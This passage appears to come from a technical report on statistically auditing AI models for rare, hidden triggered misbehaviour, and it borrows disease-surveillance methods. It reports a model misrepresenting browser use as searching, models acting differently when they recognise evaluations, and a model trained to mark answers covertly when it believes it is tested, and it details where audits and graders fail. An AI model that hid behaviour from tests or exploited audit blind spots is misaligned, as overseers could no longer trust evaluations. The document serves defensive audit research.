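The second comparison tested deployment simulation against the assumption that each category would keep its rate from the previous model. Simulation gave the better forecast for GPT-5.4 in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.66). In nine categories the rate had changed by a factor of less than 1.5, so the old rate was already a good forecast. In the other 11, where rates had changed more, simulation had the smaller error in eight. This null result matters less to an auditor looking for rare triggers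 than to a forecaster, because a behaviour that first appears in the candidate model has no useful previous rate.

### The calculator-hacking error

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

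To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond again to prefixes from its own live conversations. The model and the inputs were the same as in real use, so any difference in rates had to come from the simulated environment. The environment explained most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. The researchers suspected that the main fault was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software behind ChatGPT, and they have since corrected that difference. Without errors from the environment, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold.

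An auditor can therefore draw a representative sample of messages and still get the trigger frequency or firing rate wrong, because the model also responds to its tools and settings. For a 95% chance of including a case of calculator hacking, an auditor would have needed about 8,500 outputs at the real rate, but about 176,000 at the simulated rate.

An AI agent's tools are especially hard to reproduce because the agent may inspect files, run programs and send requests hundreds of times during one task. Letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the audit is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model imitate the tools' replies. In a test on coding tasks by OpenAI's staff, a third model tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. At first it chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model could consult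 the original session, a copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services, the error rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI later ran such a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks when it assessed GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Astra received about half as many flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

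### How rare a behaviour the study could detect

Williams and colleagues also registered a prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour, meaning one that nobody had listed in advance, would appear in GPT-5.4's real ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. They derive this threshold in the appendices from a sample of about 700,000 conversations.

The researchers assumed that their audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, which left a 0.5% chance for each. The threshold is the lowest rate, θ, that satisfies

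P(fewer than 10 cases in 700,000 conversations) ≤ 0.05 / 10

A behaviour with rate θ appears 700,000 × θ times on average in a sample of 700,000. If θ is 20 / 700,000, or 0.00286%, the average is 20 and the chance of seeing fewer than ten cases is about 0.5%.

The rule of three would give a much lower figure, 3 / 700,000 or 0.00043%. Under that rule, the sample needs to contain only three cases on average, because the rule assumes that the auditor will recognise a single case. Requiring ten cases raises that average to 15.7, and allowing for ten different behaviours raises it to 20. The stricter standard is sensible for an open-ended search, because an auditor might not see a pattern in one odd response among 700,000.

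The audit found no new behaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. How much this proves depends on the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour with ten cases, and there is little evidence for that assumption. The audit would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, but Williams and colleagues note that this is only one behaviour, and a fairly common one. The ten-case threshold is also high for a service as large as ChatGPT. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour just below the threshold could occur about 71,000 times daily.

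OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a different limit, stating that the experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The samples from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 each contained about 200,000 conversations, so a behaviour at that rate would appear only once on average. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, even a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky inputs to detect failures this rare.

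### Auditors without private data

Outside auditors seldom have access to a company's logs. One substitute is WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to the release of their anonymised chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models to forecast how often each would misbehave. The forecasts differed from the real rates by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

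Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, calculate that 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in about 0.003% of conversations. The threshold for GPT-5.4's traffic is almost the same, despite a sample seven times as large, because it requires ten cases instead of one.

GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat inputs at a rate similar to the real rate, although the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the messages. A sampling frame therefore needs only inputs that trigger a new behaviour, not examples of it. But WildChat contains few inputs of some important kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. In the six categories most relevant to AI agents, which use tools and carry out long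 tasks, the forecasting errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

An outside auditor usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. For categories of dishonest or otherwise misaligned behaviour, hiding the reasoning from the grader increased the average error on WildChat from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. For audits of agents, the choice of conversations is probably the more serious limitation.

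### What the logs leave out

OpenAI's sampling frame also has gaps. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and they excluded several kinds of traffic for privacy or practical reasons. The method itself creates other gaps. Each of these gaps could hide a different kind of trigger.

| Missing from the ChatGPT frame | Triggers that the audit could miss |
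|---|---|
| Conversations with attached files | A phrase or instruction inside a document, spreadsheet or image |
| Business accounts and OpenAI's staff | A company's name, its internal vocabulary or a specialised work task |
| API traffic, in which other companies' software calls the model | A developer's standing instructions, or text in a format that only machines produce |
| Coding sessions in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | A particular program, file or tool |
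| Temporary chats and users who withhold their data | Subjects that people prefer to keep private |
| Turns after the new response | Something that the candidate model itself said earlier, or a user's reaction to it |
| Dates after the sampling period | A date, a news event or a newly released product |
| Tools that the previous model lacked | The presence of the tool, or the content it returns |

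CrowdStrike's example, in which DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned Tibet, would probably fall into one of these gaps, because instructions for industrial software are more likely to come through an API or a coding agent than through an ordinary chat.

Omitting later turns seemed to matter little for the tracked behaviours, since Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns in preliminary experiments. Changes in users' messages between models also had a modest effect, as the largest error without faults in the environment was about 2.5-fold. But these findings concern the average rates of 20 known behaviours, so a model that misbehaves only after 1 January 2027 could pass all of those comparisons in 2026.

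The auditor needs a separate sample for each kind of input missing from the logs, because drawing more conversations from the same logs would not supply it. Otherwise, the auditor has to construct a sample, for example by changing the date in the model's instructions or putting the user's request in an attached file. If neither is possible, the auditor should name that kind of input as one the audit's conclusion does not cover.

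### When the test itself affects the behaviour

Test questions also differ from real traffic in that a model may recognise them as a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own earlier work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It judged 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones to be tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for six groups of traditional evaluations. Obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py", seemed to drive most of the judgements. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved school assignments or users trying out the model's abilities.

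If a model behaves well when it recognises a test, then the trigger condition for misbehaviour is that the input seems real. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1% of the inputs it takes to be real and on no others. If it classified inputs as GPT-5.2 did when asked, it would take about 9,460 of 10,000 inputs from real traffic to be real, and misbehave on about 95 of them. In one group of traditional evaluations, GPT-5.2 recognised 99.99% of the transcripts as tests. Only about one in 10,000 such inputs would seem real, so an audit of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour. The trigger would be present in almost 95% of inputs in use but 0.01% of the test set, an extreme case of the mismatch that theorems on hidden triggers describe in general terms.

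A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, or may not change its behaviour if it does. The evidence that models do change their behaviour is mixed. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to mention that it was being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to take harmful actions in scenarios designed to tempt it.

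Awareness of being tested can also make a model more likely to misbehave. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) used the same kind of intervention to strengthen or weaken a model's awareness of tests. In one example, weakening this awareness led the model to carry out a harmful request it had previously refused, and in another, strengthening it had the same effect. A model may comply because it treats a situation as hypothetical and therefore harmless, so an audit can overstate as well as understate the rate of misbehaviour in use.

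Other results suggest smaller effects. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Outside evaluators have nonetheless begun to discount clean results. Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra before its release and found that the model often mentioned being in an evaluation. Apollo concluded that "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about the model's alignment, according to the news site Transformer.

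Auditors cannot conclude that a model failed to recognise a test just because its written reasoning doesn't mention one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute. When asked after each interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of tests, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

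Donnelly and colleagues then trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to respond to a trigger, its own belief that it was being evaluated, by putting the symbol § in its answer without discussing this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 90.8% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, in 7.7% of answers to WildChat messages, and in none of the answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. When the researchers told the model which kind of system it was and that it was in an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%. The trigger's frequency thus depended heavily on the test set and a few words of instruction. An auditor who used only HarmBench, without those words, would have missed the behaviour.

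Real conversations reduce the problem, but replaying them with a different model may bring some of it back. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 real ones. The probability that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. In a separate experiment on real conversations only, how test-like a conversation seemed depended partly on which model had written its replies. Regenerating as many as nine of the latest messages with another model did not remove this difference.

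This makes OpenAI's figure of 5.12% less reassuring, because it came from GPT-5.2 continuing its own conversations. Before a release, a candidate model has to continue conversations that an older model began. Li and colleagues recommend using conversations from the tested model's own family. OpenAI can do this with its own logs, but an auditor who replays WildChat's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations through another company's model cannot.

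## Allowing for mistakes by the grader

The sample sizes so far assume that someone checks every flag. With a specificity of 0.999, the grader in the running example would on average raise 3 true flags and 48 false ones in an audit of 47,600 outputs, so about 6% of the flags would be true.

### Why specificity matters more than sensitivity

False alarms outnumber real cases because the grader has so many more chances to make them. Let b be the share of outputs that show the behaviour, which is π · f if there is no leakage. The share of flags that are real is then

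b · Se / (b · Se + (1 − b)(1 − Sp))

Here b is 0.00007, so the audit contains about 3 harmful outputs and more than 47,000 harmless ones. Raising the grader's sensitivity to 100% would increase the share of flags that are real only from 5.9% to 6.5%. Changes in specificity have a much larger effect, as the table shows for the same 47,600 outputs. Every row has 3 true flags.

| Grader specificity | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
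|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 476 | 0.6% |
| 0.999 | 48 | 6% |
| 0.9999 | 4.8 | 39% |
| 0.99999 | 0.5 | 86% |

Doctors face the same problem when they screen for uncommon diseases. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) gives the textbook example of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that is right 95% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test on average detects 9.5 of the 10 who are sick and wrongly flags 49.5 of the 990 who are healthy, so a person who tests positive has a 16% chance of having the disease.

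*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI graders at MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. A second AI model re-examined the flags and did not corroborate 94% of them. The second model could also have been wrong, but the flags were too unreliable for the company's analysts to use.

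### The Santa Clara antibody survey

Even a very low false-positive rate can account for most of the positive results in a survey. In early April 2020, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for antibodies to the new coronavirus (*COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, 2020). Fifty tested positive, or 1.5%. After adjusting for the sample's make-up and the test's accuracy, they estimated that 2.49% to 4.16% of the county's population had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus was much less deadly than other estimates had suggested.

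The evidence on specificity came from 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic, which could not contain the antibodies. The test wrongly flagged two of them, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. At that rate, about 17 of the survey's 50 positives would have been false. But 401 samples are too few to estimate so low a rate precisely, and the 95% interval ran from 0.1% to 1.7%. At 1.7%, the survey would have produced about 57 false positives, more than the 50 positives it found, even if nobody in the county had been infected.

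When Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the counts and allowed for this uncertainty, their 95% interval for the infection rate was 0 to 1.8%. They concluded that the data could not establish whether few people had been infected. Bendavid and colleagues had warned that a specificity below 97.9% would reduce their estimate from 2.8% to less than 1%. Their result looked more robust than it was because they reweighted the sample to match the county, which raised the positive rate from 1.5% to 2.81%, before subtracting the false positives.

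The journal version, published in 2021 under the same title, combined 14 assessments of the test's specificity, which narrowed the interval for specificity to between 99.2% and 99.7%. Before reweighting, the estimated infection rate was 1.2%, with an interval of 0.7% to 1.8% that no longer included zero. Gelman and Carpenter had objected to pooling an earlier set of 13 assessments because the test's specificity seemed to vary between them. When they allowed for that variation, their interval for the infection rate was 0.1% to 2.1%.

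### Requiring more than one positive

Veterinary surveys often cannot confirm every positive, so they need a rule for deciding when there are too many to blame on the test. Cameron and Baldock (1998), in *A new probability formula for surveys to substantiate freedom from disease*, provided the standard method. The statistician chooses a sample size n together with a cut-point c, and calls the population infected only if more than c animals test positive. The two numbers have to meet two conditions:

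- In a population free of the disease, the chance of more than c positives is small, such as 5%.
- In a population infected at the design prevalence, the chance of more than c positives is large, such as 95%.

Green's software finds the smallest sample that meets both conditions. It starts with a cut-point of zero, finds the sample size that meets the second condition, and then checks the first. If there would be too many false alarms, it raises the cut-point by one and finds a larger sample size. In one of Green's examples, the design prevalence is 10%, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 95%, and the herd has 10,000 animals. The survey needs 109 animals and a cut-point of nine. The sample would contain 5.5 positives on average if the herd were healthy and 15.3 if it were infected, so a cut-point of nine separates the two cases with at most a 5% risk of error each way. With perfect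 specificity, about 30 animals would be enough.

Users have to check whether their software counts a result equal to the cut-point as positive. The *Within Herd Sample Size Calculator* from Scotland's Rural College (SRUC) treats a herd as positive only if the number of positive results is above the cut-point. The epiR manual page on RDocumentation has an example with 194 herds and describes its cut-point as "7 or more" positives. With the example's test specificity of 98%, seven or more positives would occur in about 10% of disease-free areas. The false-alarm risk falls below 5% only if the rule requires more than seven.

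### Why unreviewed flags change the scaling

An auditor could judge a model by comparing the number of flags with a cut-point, without reading any of them, but this requires a very large sample when the behaviour is rare.

Write α for the grader's false-positive rate, 1 − Sp. A model without the behaviour produces nα flags on average. In a model with the behaviour, a share π · f of the outputs are harmful, and the grader flags these with probability Se instead of α. The expected number of extra flags is therefore

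n · π · f · (Se − α) = n · π · f · J, where J = Se + Sp − 1

The auditor has to tell these extra flags apart from chance variation in the number of false ones. That variation has a standard deviation of about √(nα). For a 5% risk of error in each direction, the two averages must be about 1.645 standard deviations from the cut-point on either side:

n · π · f · J = 1.645 · √(nα) + 1.645 · √(n(α + π · f · J))

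When false alarms greatly outnumber real cases, the two square roots are almost equal, and solving for n gives

n ≈ 10.8 · α / (π · f · J)²

When the grader sometimes flags normal behaviour by mistake, the required sample size n is inversely proportional to the square of the trigger frequency. The number of extra flags caused by the trigger grows in proportion to n, while the random variation in the flag count grows only with √n. If the trigger becomes ten times rarer, the sample has to be 100 times larger for the extra flags to stand out as clearly as before.

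In the running example, the fuller equation gives a sample size of about 2.8 million outputs, 59 times the 47,600 needed when someone checks the flags. A harmless model would produce about 2,800 flags and the affected model about 2,976, with the cut-point near 2,887. The table shows how the gap between the two sample sizes grows as the trigger becomes rarer.

| Trigger frequency | Outputs needed if someone checks every flag | Outputs needed if nobody does |
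|---|---|---|
| 1% | 475 | about 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 4,754 | about 35,000 |
| 0.01% | 47,550 | 2.8 million |
| 0.001% | 475,500 | 274 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.8 million | 27 billion |

At a trigger frequency of 1%, real flags outnumber false ones and the cut-point only about doubles the number of outputs needed. Veterinary surveys usually deal with prevalences like this. Ausvet's *FreeCalc*, an online version of Cameron and Baldock's program, does not accept a sample limit of 100,000 or more, so it could not be used to plan the audit in the running example.

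The calculation also assumes that the auditor knows the grader's false-positive rate, α, exactly. The behaviour raises the share of flagged outputs from 0.100% to 0.106%. If α were actually 0.106%, a harmless model would produce as many flags as the auditor expects from an affected one, and a larger sample would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which develops a statistical test for AI graders, bases its threshold on the same sum, the false-positive rate plus J times the failure rate that the user will tolerate. The test estimates the grader's two error rates from a small set of labelled outputs, which is too small to distinguish 0.100% from 0.106%.

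The rate can also change without warning. At MagicSchool, a supplier upgraded the model behind one grader, and the share of answers that passed its check for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a single day. The company had to investigate to establish that the grader, not the answers, had changed.

### Correcting the estimated rate

The same arithmetic can turn a count of flags into an estimate of how common the behaviour is. If p is the share of outputs that the grader flags, then

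p = b · Se + (1 − b)(1 − Sp)

The first term is the real cases that the grader catches, and the second is the false alarms. Collecting the terms in b gives p = (1 − Sp) + b(Se + Sp − 1), and therefore

b = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978). The numerator removes the expected false alarms, and the denominator allows for the cases the test misses. In the Santa Clara survey, 1.5% of tests were positive. With an assumed specificity of 0.995 and sensitivity of 0.80, the estimator gives a prevalence of 1.3%.

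The formula gives a negative estimate if the grader flags fewer outputs than its false-positive rate predicts. In the running example, an audit of 47,600 outputs produces about 51 flags on average, of which 48 are false, but the total varies by chance by about seven in either direction. Roughly a third of such audits would have fewer than 48 flags and so give a negative estimate, even though the model has the behaviour.

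Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the method to AI graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They mainly wanted to measure how often a model answers correctly, so they count a correct answer as a "positive". They estimate the grader's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set of outputs that people have also labelled. In simulations with 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers, the 95% interval from the grader's raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. The correction also removed most of the error when GPT-4.1-mini judged the win rates of six models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers.

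Their formula for the variance of the estimate shows what happens when the behaviour is rare. With m₀ harmless and m₁ harmful outputs in the calibration set, it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − b)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + b² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / J²

The last term in the brackets, which reflects uncertainty about sensitivity, is multiplied by b², so it is almost zero when b is 0.00007. The term for uncertainty about specificity is hardly reduced. Even with unlimited test outputs, the auditor would need about a million harmless calibration outputs to make the estimate of b twice as large as its standard error. Ten harmful calibration outputs would be enough to keep the sensitivity term small.

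Lee and colleagues also worked out when a grader with human calibration gives a more precise estimate than spending the same human effort on labelling test outputs directly. For rare behaviour, the grader is more precise roughly when b exceeds α/J², so the behaviour has to be more common than the grader's false alarms. In the running example, it would have to occur in 0.12% of outputs, but it occurs in only 0.007%. None of the graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set of questions.

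### Better estimators and their conditions

Other methods use the human labels more efficiently. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with prediction-powered inference, which measures the average difference between the grader's labels and human labels on a calibration sample and adjusts the overall score by that amount. The paper proves that prediction-powered estimates vary less than Rogan–Gladen's in large samples, and that a tuned version, PPI++, does as well as any standard method can. In a test on human votes between pairs of models, PPI++ and two equivalent methods gave 90% intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide, while Rogan–Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which made them almost uninformative.

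These results depend on a calibration set drawn at random from the same outputs as the test set. The simulations used between 20 and 200 labels and true rates from 10% to 90%. In the running example, a random sample of 200 outputs would have about a 1% chance of containing a harmful output. An auditor would therefore have to add harmful examples deliberately, which breaks the assumption of random sampling. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased when the calibration set has a different mix of good and bad outputs, provided the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on both sets. Prediction-powered inference becomes biased unless the auditor corrects for the different mix.

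An auditor can easily violate that remaining condition by calibrating the grader on one model and applying it to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this with two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology exam questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a Rogan–Gladen estimate with shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's, and the correction magnified the difference. PPI++, calibrated separately for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

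Fiedler shows that errors from mismatched calibration grow in proportion to 1/J, and recommends reporting J, with a confidence interval, before trusting any corrected score. This is good advice for measuring accuracy on an exam, but J is a poor guide when the behaviour is rare. The grader in the running example has a J of 0.899, far better than any in Fiedler's case study, yet 94% of its flags are false. Raising its specificity to 0.99999 would make most of its flags correct but raise J only to 0.900. An audit report should therefore give the false-positive rate, measured on the audited model's outputs.

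### How many clean outputs it takes

False alarms would matter little if the grader were specific enough. If α were 1 in 100,000, the audit would produce only one false flag for every six real ones. But the auditor has to show that the grader is that specific. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that α is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 outputs known to be clean, with no flags among them. A single false flag would raise the requirement to about 474,000.

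The auditor also has to know that the outputs are free of the hidden behaviour. The Santa Clara researchers could use blood drawn before the virus existed, but outputs from the audited model could contain it. Reading 300,000 outputs at one minute each would take a person 5,000 hours. Using outputs from an older, trusted model would take less work, but Fiedler's results show that a grader's error rates may differ between models.

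Checking the flags is far less work. The audit in the running example produces about 51 flags, which one person could read in an hour. The number of flags grows only in proportion to 1/π as the trigger becomes rarer, reaching about 4,800 at a trigger frequency of one in a million.

### Checking each flag again

Laboratories often use a cheap test first and a more accurate one on the samples that test positive. This is testing in series, and a sample counts as positive only if both tests agree. If the tests make their mistakes independently, the combined accuracy is

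Combined Se = Se₁ × Se₂

Combined Sp = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)

Suppose a human reviewer recognises 95% of harmful outputs and wrongly judges 1% of harmless ones to be harmful. Together, the grader and reviewer have a sensitivity of 0.855 and a specificity of 0.99999. Review reduces the 48 false flags to about 0.5 and keeps 2.85 of the 3 real ones. Because the reviewer misses a few cases, the auditor needs about 50,100 outputs instead of 47,600 to keep 95% confidence, which is still far fewer than the 2.8 million needed without review.

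The auditor can also rerun each flagged prompt, say five times, and require at least one more flag. In the running example, each rerun of a triggered prompt produces a flagged output with probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so 99.3% of the real cases pass. If false alarms are random, only 0.5% of them pass, which leaves about 0.2 of the 48. This takes about 255 extra model runs.

This calculation assumes that every triggered prompt has the same elicitation probability of 0.7. But Angell and colleagues found that some prompts produce a harmful answer only occasionally. If a prompt does so 1% of the time, five more runs have less than a 5% chance of producing another flag. So failing to reproduce a harmful output is not a reason to dismiss it, and someone should still read the original.

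MagicSchool now runs the same grader up to five times on each output and reports a failure only if every run agrees. It stops once a run passes the output, so most outputs need only one or two runs. The team also chose the best AI model for each of its 21 graders and rewrote most of the instructions to reserve failure for clear and serious cases. With these changes combined, the number of flags on a benchmark of 2,482 test cases fell from 4,002, of which 24 (0.6%) were real, to 88, of which 43 (49%) were real.

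The new graders also caught all 570 failures in a set that the team had written to be unmistakable, but such a set can't show whether they miss subtler failures. An auditor looking for a hidden trigger should be cautious about copying these graders, because six of them now ignore a fault unless it dominates the response, and a triggered behaviour might be a single sentence of advice or one insecure line in a long program.

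### When the second check repeats the first mistake

The product rules fail if both checks make the same mistakes. Green points out that a test can go wrong because of the animal itself, the way someone collected the sample, the person reading the result, or chance. Repeating the test only helps with causes that change between attempts. Similarly, a grader that mistakes a novelist's villain for a real threat will probably do so every time it reads the passage.

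Different AI graders also share many of their mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. On 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected under independence.

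With a correlation ρ between the mistakes of two graders on harmless outputs, the chance that both raise a false alarm is

α₁α₂ + ρ · √(α₁(1 − α₁) · α₂(1 − α₂))

If both graders have a false-positive rate of 0.001 and ρ is zero, the chance that both wrongly flag the same item is one in a million, and the second grader removes practically all of the 48 false flags. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of AI systems that label products for online shops, measured an average correlation of 0.34 between the errors of graders from different model families and 0.53 within a family. With a correlation of 0.34, about 16 of the 48 false flags would survive the second check, and with 0.53 about 25 would. Even at the lower correlation, only about 15% of the remaining flags would be real.

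Both studies measured correlations on tasks where mistakes were common, so the correlation for rare false alarms could be higher or lower. Their results still support using a second grader from a different model family rather than running the first grader again. An auditor can measure the correlation between the two graders' false alarms by having people read a sample of the flags both graders agree on.

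When graders review in series, the second reviewer sees only the cases that the first grader flagged. Even a perfect second reviewer therefore cannot recover cases that the first grader missed, which could include every case of a behaviour's subtle form if the first grader passes that form.

### Grading many outputs at once

Pooled testing reduces the number of tests instead of the number of mistakes. Robert Dorfman proposed it in 1943 as a cheaper way to screen American recruits for syphilis. The laboratory mixes blood from k people and tests the mixture once. If the result is negative, it clears all k people, and if it is positive, it tests each of them separately. When a share p of people are infected, the expected number of tests per person is

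1/k + 1 − (1 − p)^k

At a prevalence of 1%, pools of 11 need 0.196 tests per person, a saving of about 80%.

An auditor could imitate this by giving a grader many transcripts at once and asking whether any of them shows the behaviour. If b is 0.00007 and the grader is perfect, pools of 120 would cut the number of gradings from 47,600 to about 800. The model would still have to produce all 47,600 outputs. Putting several users' messages into one prompt would reduce that number, but the model would then be responding to an input unlike any in the sampling frame.

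Pooling also saves less on grading than it appears to. A laboratory pays about the same to test a mixture of samples as a single sample, but an AI grader's cost depends largely on how much text it reads, and combining 120 transcripts doesn't shorten them. Pooling mostly saves the cost of repeating the instructions for each transcript.

Mixing blood also dilutes the infected sample, sometimes below the level that the test can detect. Similarly, a grader reading pooled transcripts could overlook one harmful reply among 119 ordinary ones. If its sensitivity fell from 0.9 to 0.45, the audit would need twice as many outputs, and the additional model runs could cost more than the pooling saved. Pooling can also make false alarms more common. If each harmless transcript still had a 0.1% chance of setting off the grader, about 11% of the pools would do so. Ausvet's *Sample size for demonstration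 of freedom (detection of disease) using pooled testing*, a calculator for veterinary surveys, assumes that there are no false alarms. Before pooling transcripts, an auditor should measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity at the intended pool size, with the harmful transcript in different positions.

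## Directing the sample towards likely triggers

In the running example, a random sample of 47,600 inputs contains only about five triggered ones. An auditor who can guess which kinds of input are likely to contain the trigger can draw more of the sample from them. Veterinary services do this when they test sick animals ahead of healthy ones, and call it risk-based surveillance. This approach can make an audit many times smaller, but only if the guess is right.

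### The scenario tree

Chronic wasting disease is a fatal brain disease of deer, moose and reindeer. Between September 2017 and February 2022, eight countries in northern and eastern Europe tested 155,660 animals for it. Most were apparently healthy animals that had been hunted or slaughtered. The rest were from groups officials considered high-risk, such as animals that looked ill, died of unknown causes, failed a meat inspection or died on the roads. These groups accounted for 16% of the tests but 48% of the cases (15 of 31).

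Koutsoumanis, Allende and colleagues (2023), in their report for the European Food Safety Authority, *Monitoring of chronic wasting disease (CWD) (IV)*, assessed the programme using a scenario tree, which Meletis and colleagues describe as the reference method for complex surveillance systems. The first branches divide the population into strata, which are groups with different risks. The remaining branches follow the animals in each stratum through infection and detection, as in the scrapie example.

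For one of their scenarios, Koutsoumanis and colleagues assumed that 5% of adult animals were high-risk and that these animals were five times as likely to be infected as the rest, which is a relative risk of 5. A relative risk gives only the ratio between the strata. To turn it into probabilities, the statistician scales the risks so that their average over the whole population equals the design prevalence. The average relative risk here is

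0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2

Dividing each relative risk by 1.2 gives adjusted risks of 4.17 and 0.83. At a design prevalence of 1%, about 4.2% of high-risk animals and 0.83% of low-risk animals are infected.

Multiplying these figures by the sensitivity of the test gives the probability that one sampled animal reveals the disease. Call this p₁ for high-risk animals and p₂ for low-risk ones. If the survey tests n₁ and n₂ animals from the two strata, then

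Total sensitivity = 1 − (1 − p₁)^n₁ × (1 − p₂)^n₂

The table follows the calculation for a single district, with an average test sensitivity of 0.93.

| | High-risk animals | Low-risk animals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 5% | 95% |
| Relative risk | 5 | 1 |
| Adjusted risk | 4.17 | 0.83 |
| Probability of infection | 4.2% | 0.83% |
| Probability that one animal reveals the disease | 3.9% | 0.78% |
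| Animals needed for 95% sensitivity | 76 | 384 |

A survey can also combine the strata. Testing 40 high-risk and 200 low-risk animals would give a sensitivity of about 96%.

Two programmes of similar size can therefore differ greatly in sensitivity. Latvia tested 3,087 animals and Poland 3,505, but the estimated sensitivity of their programmes was 24% and 96% respectively, assuming that 1% of the animals in an infected district carry the disease. About 85% of the Polish animals in the analysis were high-risk, compared with 4% of the Latvian ones. Poland also had 16 districts to cover, while Latvia had 240.

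### Applying the tree to a model

Suppose the auditor in the running example suspects that the trigger involves politics. Political conversations make up 1% of inputs, and the auditor believes they contain half of the triggered inputs. The trigger frequency among them would then be 0.5 × 0.0001 / 0.01 = 0.5%, 50 times the overall frequency. Each graded output would reveal the behaviour with probability 0.005 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.00315, so auditing 950 political conversations would give the same 95% sensitivity as a random sample of 47,600 inputs.

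Those 950 conversations provide no evidence about the other half of the triggered inputs, which are scattered among the remaining 99% of inputs. About 1 in 20,000 of those inputs contains the trigger, so an equally sensitive search of them would take about 94,000 more conversations.

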